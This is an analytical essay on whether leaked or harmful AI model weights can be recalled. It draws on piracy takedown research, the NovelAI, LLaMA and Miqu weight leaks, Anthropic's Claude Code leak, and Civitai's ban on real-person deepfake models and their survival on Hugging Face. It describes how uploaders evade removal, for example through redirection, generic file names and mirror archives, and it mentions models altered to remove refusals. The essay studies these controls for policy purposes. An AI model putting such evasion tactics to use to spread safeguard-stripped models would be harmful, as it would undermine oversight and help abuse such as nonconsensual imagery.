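A redistributor who makes a file easier for strangers to find also makes it easier for hosts and police to find. Lauinger and colleagues report that many uploaders of pirated files hid their links behind redirection services to hinder automated searches. Uploaders could also make visitors solve a puzzle before reaching the file, but this made more work for the people they wanted to attract. Peer-to-peer sharing, in which users send files directly to one another, has no central host to close. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) argues that peer-to-peer sharing was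 too complicated for all but a small group of expert users. That seems overstated, since five sites listing peer-to-peer files were among the 100 most visited in the United States in October 2011.

Models also go out of date much faster than films, so even a few months' delay is useful against a leaked closed model. Obsolescence helps much less against open models altered to remove refusals, because each new open release gives people a better model to alter. An old model that can write convincing scam emails can also still do so after newer models appear.

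### The chance that every copy disappears

The more public copies of a file there are, the harder it is to remove them all. Suppose each copy has a 90 percent chance of removal, an invented figure, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that all *n* copies disappear is then 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 73 percent for three copies and 35 percent for ten.

Pirated films and programs often had many more copies than that. On one site that Lauinger and colleagues studied, the median item in March 2012 had 43 download links. With 43 independent copies, the chance of removing them all would be about 1 percent.

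Deletions are rarely independent, though, because several copies may sit on the same host. The median item had links to 16 hosts. If each host deletes either all its copies or none, the chance of removing everything rises to 19 percent. If all the copies are on a single model hub, the chance is 90 percent, however many copies there are. Hosts sometimes delete in bulk. Over two days, one removed more than 2,800 of the links the researchers were tracking, compared with about 400 on a normal day.

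Hosts also differ in how willing they are to cooperate. Suppose nine of ten copies each have a 99 percent chance of removal and the tenth, on a host that ignores complaints, has a 10 percent chance. The average is about 90 percent, but the chance of removing all ten is only 9 percent, compared with 35 percent if each copy had a 90 percent chance. Persuading the uncooperative host would then help more than getting the other nine to act faster.

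The calculation leaves out private copies. If 1,000 people have the file and each has a 1 percent chance of ever uploading it again, we should expect about ten new uploads, and at least one is almost certain. Even removing every public copy may therefore be temporary, so it makes sense to ask how much of the time the file is available.

### How much of the time a file is available

Suppose a file has one public copy. If a host removes the copy after 30 days and it reappears two days later, the file is available for 30 days out of every 32, or 94 percent of the time. If the copy stays up for one day and takes ten to return, the file is available one day in 11, or 9 percent of the time.

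Faster removal accounts for most of that improvement. Removing the file after one day instead of 30 reduces its availability to 33 percent if it still returns two days later. Delaying its return from two days to ten reduces availability only to 75 percent if the file still stays up for 30 days.

Enforcement against piracy was closer to the slow case. Lauinger and colleagues repeatedly checked 1.4 million links across 50 hosts and found that more than half the links on most hosts lasted at least 30 days. Some uploaders used a service that automatically replaced deleted files. If a replacement takes an hour, a file that hosts delete every day is still available 96 percent of the time. A deleted model may take longer to return if somebody has to upload it by hand, as people have done with banned models.

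Extra copies also make fast removal less effective. If ten independent copies are each available 9 percent of the time, at least one is available 61 percent of the time.

A drug market that was available 9 percent of the time, or about one day in 11, would lose most of its trade. But if a model file were available that often, someone who checked every day for 11 days could download it and keep it. Low availability mainly stops people who give up after a failed search. It may stop more people than this calculation implies, because some may not find a file that returns at a new address.

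### Closing Megaupload and kino.to

Digital piracy is a closer precedent than drugs, because people can easily copy and keep pirated films, as they can model files. The largest closure was of Megaupload, a site where users stored files and shared links to them. US authorities shut it in January 2012, taking 25 million gigabytes of data offline, and police arrested its founder in New Zealand.

Danaher and Smith compared 12 countries to see how Megaupload's closure affected lawful film sales. In Spain, nearly 17 percent of internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site in the month before the closure, compared with under 2 percent in the United States. Sales rose more in countries where more people had used the sites, as expected if the closure turned pirates into customers. They estimated that the closure raised film studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the next 18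 weeks.

Peukert and colleagues looked at cinema revenue instead, comparing films that had been on Megaupload with films that had not. Only films showing in many cinemas gained from the site's closure, and the average effect was negative. They suggest that pirates had been recommending smaller films to people who then bought tickets. If so, sales are an unreliable guide to how much piracy a closure prevents.

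Most pirated items remained available because many hosts had copies. Lauinger and colleagues conclude that closing even a site as large as Megaupload had little immediate effect on availability. The rise in digital sales suggests that some people still stopped looking for pirated copies, so a takedown can change behaviour without removing every copy.

Fear among other hosts probably contributed. Fileserve, a rival, let users download only files they had uploaded themselves, which made the site useless for sharing. But new hosts began to appear slightly faster after the closure. Software for running one cost as little as $200, so scaring established companies did not keep newcomers out.

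Closing kino.to, the dominant German site for pirated films, achieved less. Police seized it in June 2011 and arrested its operators. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked the browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK. Before the closure, kino.to received 79 percent of German visits to piracy sites, but its users reduced their visits to such sites by only 27 percent. Among all Germans in the data, visits fell by 4.5 percent, with no sign of more lawful viewing.

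A new site took over part of the trade after four weeks. Within another month, it and an older competitor each had about a third of the visits, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. To repeat the operation, police would have needed to close several sites instead of one.

News coverage of kino.to's closure may have increased piracy. Among people who had never used the site but clicked on an article about the closure, visits to piracy sites rose by about 35 percent. The increase came mainly from articles that named other sites or told readers they had nothing to fear from the law. The group had only 100 people, who may have clicked because they were already curious about piracy. Still, this is more direct evidence of a publicity effect than the rise in drug sales after the Silk Road founder's sentence, because it tracks what individual readers did next. A public announcement that names a banned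 model could have the same effect.

The results probably differed partly because Megaupload held the files, while kino.to mostly listed links to files on other sites. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) argue that replacing a list of links is much easier than replacing the files. If that applies to models, deleting a page that links to a harmful model should achieve less than deleting the model from its host.

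### Blocking one site or many

In the UK, courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in three rounds, which gave Danaher and colleagues a better chance to isolate what makes enforcement work. The blocks did not delete any files. The researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

In 2012 the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in the country. Its users moved to similar sites or used virtual private networks, which can get around a block by making a user appear to be in another country. Their use of legal streaming services showed no lasting increase.

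Blocking 19 sites in November 2013 had a different result. Affected users visited lawful services more and used fewer pirated files from hosting sites, although their use of peer-to-peer sites did not fall. A year later the providers blocked another 53 sites. Visits to those sites fell by 88 percent, visits to unblocked piracy sites also fell, and affected users used lawful services 7 to 12 percent more.

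Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. Most users already know another site when one closes, but many have to search when dozens close together. This fits the evidence on booters, where seizing about half the services at once reduced attacks for several weeks.

The three rounds also took place in different years. Netflix had arrived in the UK only in January 2012, so people who lost a piracy site in 2014 had better legal alternatives. Those alternatives, rather than the number of sites blocked, may explain some of the improvement. Piracy among the heaviest users was already falling slightly before the 2014 blocks, so the estimated drop in visits to unblocked piracy sites is probably too large.

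The research also has a possible conflict of interest. In an earlier version of the paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclose that their research programme receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the big studios, but say that no outside party controls the work. Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that he can publish his results whatever the studios think of them. The finding that blocking The Pirate Bay did not increase lawful viewing somewhat supports his claim.

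Removing files from search results is another way to make them harder to find. Danaher and colleagues cite a study of e-books in which sales of particular titles rose after a company sent takedown notices for them and had the pirated copies removed from search results.

All these studies measure success partly by whether people switch to a lawful product. A film pirate can subscribe to Netflix, but no lawful service will knowingly help someone commit fraud, so people who want a model for that purpose may search longer before giving up.

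### Modified phone apps

Modified phone apps are perhaps the closest match to models with their refusals removed. Someone changes a developer's app to unlock paid features or remove adverts, then gives it away through an unofficial app market. *App-solutely Modded* surveyed 19 operators of such markets and 717 developers whose apps had been modified. It also tested how 23 leading markets handled copyright complaints, and found the notices "unusable at scale".

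The markets' operators profit from the apps and make complaints hard to file. The trade is also large. An earlier study, *ModZoo* (Saavedra, Dutta and colleagues, 2024), analysed more than 146,000 apps from just 13 of the most popular markets. If a developer's app were on all 23 leading markets and each complaint took 15 minutes, filing one with every market would take almost six hours, and any market could then put the app back.

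Model files are more concentrated than sellers, since most people get them from a few large hubs. A cooperative hub can delete a file much more easily than a developer can get it removed from many hostile markets. The results for apps are a better guide to what happens after a file leaves the large hubs.

Copyright may also be ill-suited to suppressing many harmful models. A takedown notice requires an owner who objects to the copying, but developers of open-weight models often give everyone permission to alter and share them. A developer whose closed model leaked would have a stronger reason to object.

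Phone makers control the devices, so they can also block apps from being installed. In 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones would stop installing apps from unverified developers in 2026. That could make a modified app useless to many people even if they can still download it. Model weights run on general-purpose computers, where no single company decides which files the owner may open.

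## What happened when developers tried to recall leaked weights?

The best-known leaks of model weights involve the image service NovelAI in 2022, Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. NovelAI and Meta sent takedown notices, while Mistral apparently let its model circulate.

### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and pictures. Its image model was a version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, further trained on anime-style art. According to the copy of Wikipedia at iiab.live, the service had a data breach on October 6, 2022, and its source code leaked. The company's later complaints show that weights leaked too.

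According to notices quoted in a Hugging Face discussion thread, NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, complained to Google on November 12 that people were using shared notebooks to distribute the leaked weights. These notebooks are small programs that run in a web browser. Another notice, which GitHub (2022) filed under November 30, covers a software project on its site and 23 copies of it. The project included some of Anlatan's code, but its instructions only linked to downloads of the leaked files, so deleting it would have made the files harder to find without removing them. Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had caught the same user.

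By then the breach was 55 days old, and people were merging the leaked weights into their own models. Many later anime-style models are widely believed to descend from NovelAI's, although their makers rarely documented what went into them. Hosts that check names or hashes would have missed these merged models, which probably did more than the notices to end interest in the original file. Hobbyists later moved to newer open image models, such as Stability AI's SDXL, released in July 2023.

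### LLaMA

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set on an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. BitTorrent is a peer-to-peer system with no central host. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent both sites takedown requests.

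One user quickly got the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA running on a laptop, and another ran the largest version, with 65 billion weights, on a single data-centre chip. A programmer turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. He said he had obtained his copy legitimately. If so, recalling every leaked copy would not have stopped him.

Meta's March 20 notice to GitHub targeted a project that helped people download the weights. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a host that promptly removes material after a notice avoids liability for it. The person who posted the material can reply with a counter-notice, and the host can restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. Anyone who sends a counter-notice must give a name and address and accept a US court's jurisdiction, which many anonymous uploaders would rather avoid.

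Some recipients contested Meta's requests anyway. Henderson and Lemley (2024) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people disputed its claims. Someone posted a draft counter-notice online, with blanks for the sender's name and address, arguing that LLaMA had learned facts and ideas, which copyright does not cover, from public text, and that its weights were the functional product of an algorithm. To keep the material offline, Meta would have had to sue and risk a ruling that it had no copyright in any of its weights.

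The licence did restrain some people. Stanford researchers held back the weights of Alpaca, a model they had built on LLaMA, while they discussed it with Meta. But a developer concerned about safety would most want to stop users who wouldn't ask permission.

Meta sent its GitHub notice about 17 days after the leak. In July 2023, about 137 days after the leak, it released a better model, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. After that, few people had a reason to look for the leaked version.

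### Miqu

In late January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a language model called "miqu". Many people guessed that it came from Mistral, which had sometimes released models with little announcement. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, as VentureBeat reported. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2.

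Even so, it was among the best models anyone could download. The AI news site The Decoder reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4.

Mistral does not appear to have sought a recall. Mensch reportedly commented on the upload, suggesting that the poster credit the company. The model was old and the leak advertised Mistral's abilities, so the company may have seen little to gain from seeking one. It could have pressured the customer whose employee leaked the file, which would discourage other customers from leaking files but could not retrieve any copies.

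Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, including a version about the same size as miqu. Miqu was therefore among the best downloadable models for less than three months.

### Does copyright cover weights?

US copyright requires a human author. For AI-generated pictures and text, the US Copyright Office asks whether a person had creative control over the result. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably fail the same test. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated and partly random process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. Weights may also be purely functional, like a procedure, and copyright does not protect procedures.

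The developer's strongest argument is that people do shape the result. For example, researchers have assembled datasets to give a model a particular political viewpoint. Henderson and Lemley accept that this is some control but compare it to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which the Copyright Office does not treat as authorship.

Terms of use are another option for a developer, but they bind only people who have dealt with the company. Someone who downloads a leaked file from a stranger hasn't agreed to them. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use.

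As of 2026, no US court seems to have decided whether a developer holds copyright in its weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes trained weights as the product of training rather than human authorship, which favours Henderson and Lemley's view. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), published by the law firm Cooley in August, reports that courts and regulators are still working through intellectual property questions about open-weight models.

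A Chinese court has also used unfair competition law to protect a model. The company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched a filter in June 2020 that turned faces into cartoon characters. Yiruike, which runs a rival app, added a similar filter seven weeks later. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court compared the two models and found their architecture and some of their internal data nearly identical. Yiruike could not show that its model was substantially different. In March 2025 the court upheld a ruling against it for unfair competition, but not for copyright infringement.

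China's Supreme People's Court later chose the dispute as a "typical case" to help other courts rule consistently, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). The ruling could help a developer whose weights turn up in a competitor's product. It would be much less useful against an anonymous person who shares a file for free, because the court's reasoning depended on the rival having taken a commercial advantage.

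Courts have paid more attention to the reverse question of whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. According to The Decoder's coverage of the German ruling, a Munich court decided that they can and London's High Court decided that they do not, within days of each other. In the United States, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the Copyright Act does not settle the question. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a novelist or record company might be able to demand a model's removal even when its developer cannot.

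A takedown notice can work even when the copyright claim is doubtful, because hosts usually act before any court has examined it. The developer may lose this early advantage once someone files a counter-notice.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

There is no publicly known leak or theft of weights from a leading laboratory in 2025 or 2026. A theft could still have happened, because a government or rival company that stole weights would probably keep quiet, and the laboratory might never notice.

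Several incidents that sound similar involved something other than leaked weights. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of illegally extracting Claude's capabilities through large networks of accounts, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The companies would have been learning from the model's answers, not copying its weights. The music-generation company Suno was breached in November 2025 but said the incident mainly involved outdated source code, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*.

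The incident most like a recall of weights began on March 31, 2026, when Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. A file in a software update pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). People copied the code across GitHub within hours. Anthropic said the leak did not include model weights, according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic Scrambles to Contain Major Leak of 'Claude Code' Secrets* (2026).

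Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice that evening. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* explains that the notice named one project and nearly 100 copies of it, but also alleged that "all or most" of the related copies were infringing, so GitHub disabled the whole network of 8,100. Schechner (2026), in The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent*, reported that Anthropic had forced the removal of more than 8,000 copies and adaptations by the next morning, a figure that greatly overstates how much leaked code GitHub removed. Meta's LLaMA notice had included almost the same "all or most" phrase.

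Many of the disabled projects were copies of code that Anthropic had deliberately made public. Within hours the company narrowed its request to one project and 96 copies, about 1.2 percent of the original total, and GitHub restored the others.

The takedown was fast, but a Korean developer had already used a rival company's AI to rewrite the core of the tool overnight in another programming language. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that about 100,000 people bookmarked the rewrite and that it was still online at the end of April. Whether the rewrite infringes copyright is untested. Anthropic's claim to the original may also be weak, since Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90 percent of its own code.

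Weights should be easier to recall than this code in some ways. A large model is far bigger than the exposed file, which was only about 60 megabytes. An AI can rewrite a program from its source code in a night, but nobody can recreate a large model's weights just by reading them. Further training or merging can disguise a copy, but whoever does it still needs the weights first.

Developers have a weaker copyright claim to weights than to source code, because people write at least some of the code. A developer that used copyright to recall a dangerous model could face the same objections Meta did, and a takedown notice as broad as Anthropic's could also remove lawful projects.

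### Did suppression reduce use?

Nobody seems to have measured how many people used NovelAI's model, LLaMA or miqu before and after any takedown, so there is no direct evidence that the notices reduced use, though they may have kept some people from finding the files. The timing suggests that newer models did more to reduce use than the notices did. Meta gave up on its requests while people were still adapting LLaMA, and miqu fell out of favour without any known campaign to remove it.

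Darknet users also need a substitute, but they move because police have shut down the old market. Users of leaked models switched even though they could have kept the old file. A developer can therefore make a leaked model obsolete by publishing a better one, which police can't do with drugs.

Releasing a better model to replace a leaked one helps only if the developer's concern is commercial. Llama 2 drew people away from the leaked LLaMA, but it also widened access to the same capabilities and gave people a better model to strip of its safeguards.

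### A leak with no open substitute

None of the three leaks shows what would happen if someone leaked a model far ahead of every open one. LLaMA was the closest case, and the lack of a good alternative seems to have made people work harder to copy it and fit it onto cheaper machines. A stronger model would probably attract even more effort, including from people with enough money to run it.

A recall could still delay access for some time in that case. Suppose open models would take six months to catch up. If takedowns kept most people from getting the file for the first two months, they would limit access for a third of that period. The benefit would be much smaller if the developer took 55 days to act, as Anlatan did on GitHub, because almost all of those two months would already have passed.

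The six months could also shrink. Researchers say China's open-weight models are closing the capability gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

All three leaked models also became public almost immediately, so the developers at least knew what they had lost. Someone who stole a much more valuable model might use it privately or sell it to a few buyers, who would have their own reasons not to share it. Developers would then have no public copies to target with takedown notices.

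## What happened when a platform banned models of real people?

NovelAI, Meta and Anthropic each tried to recall one leaked product, but in May 2025 Civitai, a model hub for image generation, banned a whole category of files and deleted tens of thousands of them. Each file made an image model depict a real person, usually a woman, and many users wanted the files to make sexual images without that person's consent. The ban is the closest thing to a natural experiment with model weights, because a leading hub stopped hosting one kind of file on a known date while other hubs kept hosting it.

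### Real-person models before the ban

Most of the banned models were small add-on files called adapters. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected records of 231,252 models on Civitai up to January 2025. Of the adapters, 33,804 (about 15 percent) carried the site's tag for models of identifiable people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", downloaded 14.9 million times in total. They labelled about 2,000 real-person models by hand and found that 96 percent depicted women.

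Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual images of real people on the site, but not models of those people, so anyone could download a model and make the images at home.

The 100 most popular celebrity models averaged about 14,000 downloads each, and the rest averaged about 390. Deleting models from the platform in May 2025 could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Deletion probably had the best chance of working for the least popular models, because few people had a copy to upload again.

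Replacements were also quick to make. Hawkins and colleagues report that some uploaders needed as few as 20 photographs, and that training could take about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. A determined user who lost access to an adapter could therefore make another, but a casual user would have to learn how or find somebody willing to do it.

### Payment companies force a change

Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. It banned several kinds of extreme content on April 23, 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money on it. Civitai told users in its announcement that "some things have to change in order to continue operating".

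The people who made the models probably had little income to lose. Hawkins and colleagues found that celebrity models had received about $1,500 in tips through the site's virtual currency, or roughly four cents per model. Payment companies could pressure Civitai because the site needed to accept cards. The same pressure would not work on an archive run by volunteers who charge nothing.

On May 23 Civitai announced a complete ban on models of real people and said new laws in the United States and Europe were part of the reason. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media predicted that the ban would make it significantly harder to produce nonconsensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

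Civitai gave uploaders a short grace period before it deleted their models. Users had started organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, after the site signalled that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. The announcement of the ban sped up their work.

Police closed AlphaBay without warning its users, whereas Civitai's users had a month between the first restrictions and the ban, and then the grace period. Some notice is fair to people who have made something lawful, such as a model for satirical pictures of a politician, but it also gives everyone else time to make copies.

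### Over 5,000 models reappear on Hugging Face

In July 2025 a reporter found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wagner and Cetinic had given him a list of the models Civitai had deleted, which numbered at least 50,000. The files on Hugging Face had generic names that didn't show whom they depicted, but the archivists ran a separate index that matched each file to its original description.

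The figure of 50,000 deletions is plausible, although Wagner and Cetinic had counted only 33,804 adapters in January. Users were uploading almost 2,400 celebrity models a month by December 2024, and four more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 43,000. Uploads may also have sped up, and Civitai may have deleted some models that lacked the tag.

Hawkins and colleagues had found only about 200 models of real people on Hugging Face in December 2024. The rise to over 5,000 suggests that the ban led people to move many files there, but the two searches were very different. Hawkins and colleagues ignored files with few downloads and looked for certain words in models' names, so they would have missed most files with generic names.

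Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still up more than a week later, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article by the AI news site Transformer. When Transformer sent the company links to the models it had examined, Hugging Face removed some but left others online, including a video model whose description alluded to a film an actress made at 15. It also did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A company spokesperson said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they knew of.

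It is unclear how many of the files broke Hugging Face's rules. The company prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, but an adapter can also produce ordinary portraits. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that expressly banned models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues argue that all the real-person models they found probably broke another clause, which prohibits publishing content without the consent of the people it represents.

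Hugging Face still seems to remove some models and leave similar ones online. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that the company had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others online (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

### How many of the deleted models survived?

The reporter found about a tenth of the models that Civitai had deleted. More than that must have survived, because he found only files listed in one index and stored on one hub, and volunteers were still uploading more. Others circulated outside the hubs. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) reports links to peer-to-peer downloads of 156 adapters depicting 141 female celebrities. Still, nobody has shown that most of the 50,000 models became publicly available again.

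In *Monet*, a broader survey published in September 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin searched eight hubs for image models that openly advertised a harmful use. They used 99 keywords, then had an AI model classify each result from its description and sample pictures. They found 23,947 such models, counting each version and each hub's copy separately.

The survey covers much more than the models Civitai banned. Its definition of "harmful" includes anything that at least one of seven hubs prohibits or restricts. About 73 percent of the models produce sexualised poses, which Civitai allows. Many imitate copyrighted characters, and only 935, or 4 percent, reproduce the likeness of a real person.

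That is a small number compared with the 50,000 Civitai deleted, so far fewer people may now advertise such models openly. But the researchers used only ten keywords for this category. Uploaders usually name these models after the person they depict, so a search for general terms would miss many of them.

According to Wang and colleagues, hubs had copied 40.76 percent of the 23,947 models from other hubs. Most of these copies are in a single archive that exists to copy models from other sites. All 8,318 of the archive's models are copies, compared with about 9 percent of the models on the other hubs.

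The archive also listed 997 models that people could still get after Civitai had removed them. These make up 12 percent of the archive's harmful models and about 4 percent of all the models in the survey. Neither percentage is the share of removed models that stayed available, because calculating that would require the total number of similar models Civitai had removed.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives a much higher figure. For 41 days in early 2026, the researchers monitored part of an anonymous message board where users requested and shared sexual images of real people. They collected 4,216 working links to models, including 1,451 to models that their publishers described as sexually explicit. A single public archive supplied 98.7 percent of the explicit models, and 63.0 percent of the models shared through it had disappeared from their original host at least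 once. The researchers do not name the archive, so it may not be the one that Wang and colleagues surveyed.

Cui and colleagues conclude that harmful models are difficult to remove once published, and that hubs should concentrate on preventing publication. The conclusion may be right, but their sample can't show how often removal fails, because it includes only links that still worked and so leaves out any model whose copies had all disappeared.

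The survival rate depends on the missing total, which is how many explicit models the hubs deleted. If the 63 percent figure holds for these models, about 900 of them had survived a deletion. That would be a 90 percent survival rate if hubs had deleted 1,000 explicit models, but under 2 percent if they had deleted 50,000. The 63 percent figure would be the same in both cases.

The difference between 12 and 63 percent is less surprising given how the samples differ. Message board users have the most reason to share an archive link when the original is gone, so the message board sample probably overrepresents deleted models. Many of the explicit models in that sample also depicted real people, which gave both Civitai and Hugging Face reasons to remove them. Only 4 percent of the models in the larger survey depicted real people, so Civitai's ban did not apply to most of them.

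### Did developers move to the archive?

*Monet* also describes a sudden migration from Civitai in April 2025. More harmful models have creation dates in that month than in any other, and 62 percent of those models are on the archive it surveyed. Of the April models on the archive, 79 percent are dated April 24, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of platform.

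It seems more likely that whoever runs the archive imported the models in bulk. The archive collects models from other hubs, so an entry there does not mean the developer chose to move. The survey's other figures imply that at least 580 entries carry the April 24 date. It seems unlikely that hundreds of independent developers would act within a day, but one person with a program could easily copy that many models.

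The import may still have been a response to the new rules. If so, one operator protected hundreds of models without their developers having to do anything. Unlike a darknet vendor's business, a model can be moved without its developer's help or even knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also report that Civitai's restrictions hardly affected new uploads, with 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May. These numbers can't show whether the ban worked, because Civitai announced it on May 23, after most of the May uploads, and only 4 percent of the models in the survey were of the kind it covered.

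The timing of the survey creates another problem. The researchers' data run to May 2026, and their counts of uploads for April and May 2025 leave out any model that Civitai had deleted by the time they searched. The counts therefore would not reveal a successful purge of real-person models.

Civitai's own enforcement may also be incomplete. A later revision of *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports searches from May 2026 for coded terms that people often use for nonconsensual sexual images. The results suggest that Civitai still hosts a substantial number of models for making such images, although a search term alone can't confirm what a model does.

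### A few hundred accounts and one host

Most of the archive's entries link to files on other sites. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the harmful files to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. Before the ban, 2,804 people had uploaded celebrity models to Civitai. The two groups uploaded different kinds of models, but preserving a collection evidently takes far fewer people than creating one.

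Because the files are concentrated in 424 accounts, Hugging Face could remove all 3,820 by closing those accounts, at least until someone uploaded them again. Reporting files one at a time is much slower, particularly when their names don't show what they contain. Four-fifths of the repositories (the folders in which Hugging Face stores models) had either no description or an empty one.

Closing whole accounts could also remove a lot of harmless material. Two of the repositories each held the same 9,982 files, and the researchers had identified only 365 of them as harmful. They may have missed some, but the rest probably include many ordinary art styles and fictional characters. Deleting both repositories would repeat the mistake of Anthropic's overly broad notice to GitHub. Because the archivists re-upload exact copies, Hugging Face could instead remove only the files whose hashes match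 those of known harmful models, without needing another company's cooperation.

Closing the archive's index would probably achieve less than deleting the files. The German piracy index kino.to was partly replaced four weeks after it was shut down, and an index of models is fairly small and easy to copy. Until someone replaced it, though, users would have trouble telling which of the generically named files they wanted.

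People on the message board that Cui and colleagues studied relied heavily on one archive, much as darknet users gather on one surviving market. Before the ban, someone looking for a model of an actress could search for her name on Civitai. Now they may have to learn about an archive first, which may stop people who would have tried the models only because they were easy to find. But each person has to learn about it only once, and other users are happy to tell them where it is.

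### Did people use the models less?

Nobody seems to have measured how much people used real-person models before and after the ban. Harmful models in the archive that Wang and colleagues surveyed average about 23,000 downloads each, compared with 1,500 on Civitai, but these figures don't show how use changed or whether the archive became more popular than Civitai. Archivists may prefer popular models, and the archive may have copied download totals along with the rest of each model's page.

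Medeiros and colleagues come closest to measuring a change. They analysed 282,154 posts from an anonymous message board where users discussed how to make sexual images of real people. Mentions of adapters, models, guides and other resources briefly surged in July and August 2025. The researchers suggest that people may have started sharing resources there because Civitai no longer hosted them.

Their data begin on June 9, more than two weeks after Civitai announced the ban. Without posts from April or early May, we can't tell whether the summer figures were high by earlier standards. The surge began about six weeks after the announcement, so it could also have had other causes. Wagner and Cetinic note that UK visitors lost access to Civitai in late July. 404 Media also reported that month that Hugging Face had the deleted models. That article may have sent readers there, just as news coverage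 of kino.to's closure had led some readers to piracy sites.

Even with good data on use, the effect of Civitai's ban would be hard to separate from that of two other events in May 2025. MrDeepFakes, a prominent site for sexual deepfakes, closed on May 4. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish such images, then became law in the United States.

Individual posts do show that the ban caused some inconvenience. In July 2025 one user wrote that people had been forced to make new celebrity adapters privately since the ban. The user reported being unable to find adapters for two women but had found a third adapter, so the ban had made searching less reliable but not impossible.

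People who could not make images themselves rarely got them by asking others. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for images, and only 62 received a reply that supplied one. Their software may have missed some replies, but that alone can't explain so low a rate. Losing ready-made adapters may therefore matter a good deal to people who lack the skill to make their own.

Some users learn to make the images from others. The researchers identified 71 named users who started posting images after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who taught or shared resources. Medeiros and colleagues see these teachers as a good target for enforcement. To tell whether teaching leads people to post, we would need to know how many people talked to a teacher and never made anything, because the most motivated users would probably seek out teachers anyway.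 More than 95 percent of posts were anonymous, so these 71 users may not be typical.

People can also pay someone to make a new model. Wang and colleagues found a group of 668 connected models that advertised a made-to-order service with 914 completed commissions. Most of these models depicted fictional characters, but a similar business could make a replacement for a deleted adapter of a real person.

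The strongest reason to doubt that the ban greatly reduced harm is that many people no longer need a special adapter, because some newer tools can produce a sexual image or video from a single photograph. Of the images and videos that Cui and colleagues collected, 55.8 percent depicted people who were not celebrities. An earlier study found only 4.7 percent, but it covered a site that allowed only celebrities, so the increase partly reflects where researchers looked. Hardly anyone would have published an adapter of a classmate or colleague on Civitai, so the ban did little for most victims who were not celebrities.

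Visitors to Hugging Face can use some of the newer tools there in a web browser. A letter published in July by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites a test of nine highly ranked image editors on the site, seven of which readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman. The test comes from an audit by AI Forensics. *Unmoderated by Design* found signs that only 3 percent of the tools it examined checked the images they produced. A person who can use one of these editors has little reason to look for a deleted adapter.

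## Can language models stripped of their refusals be removed from public sites?

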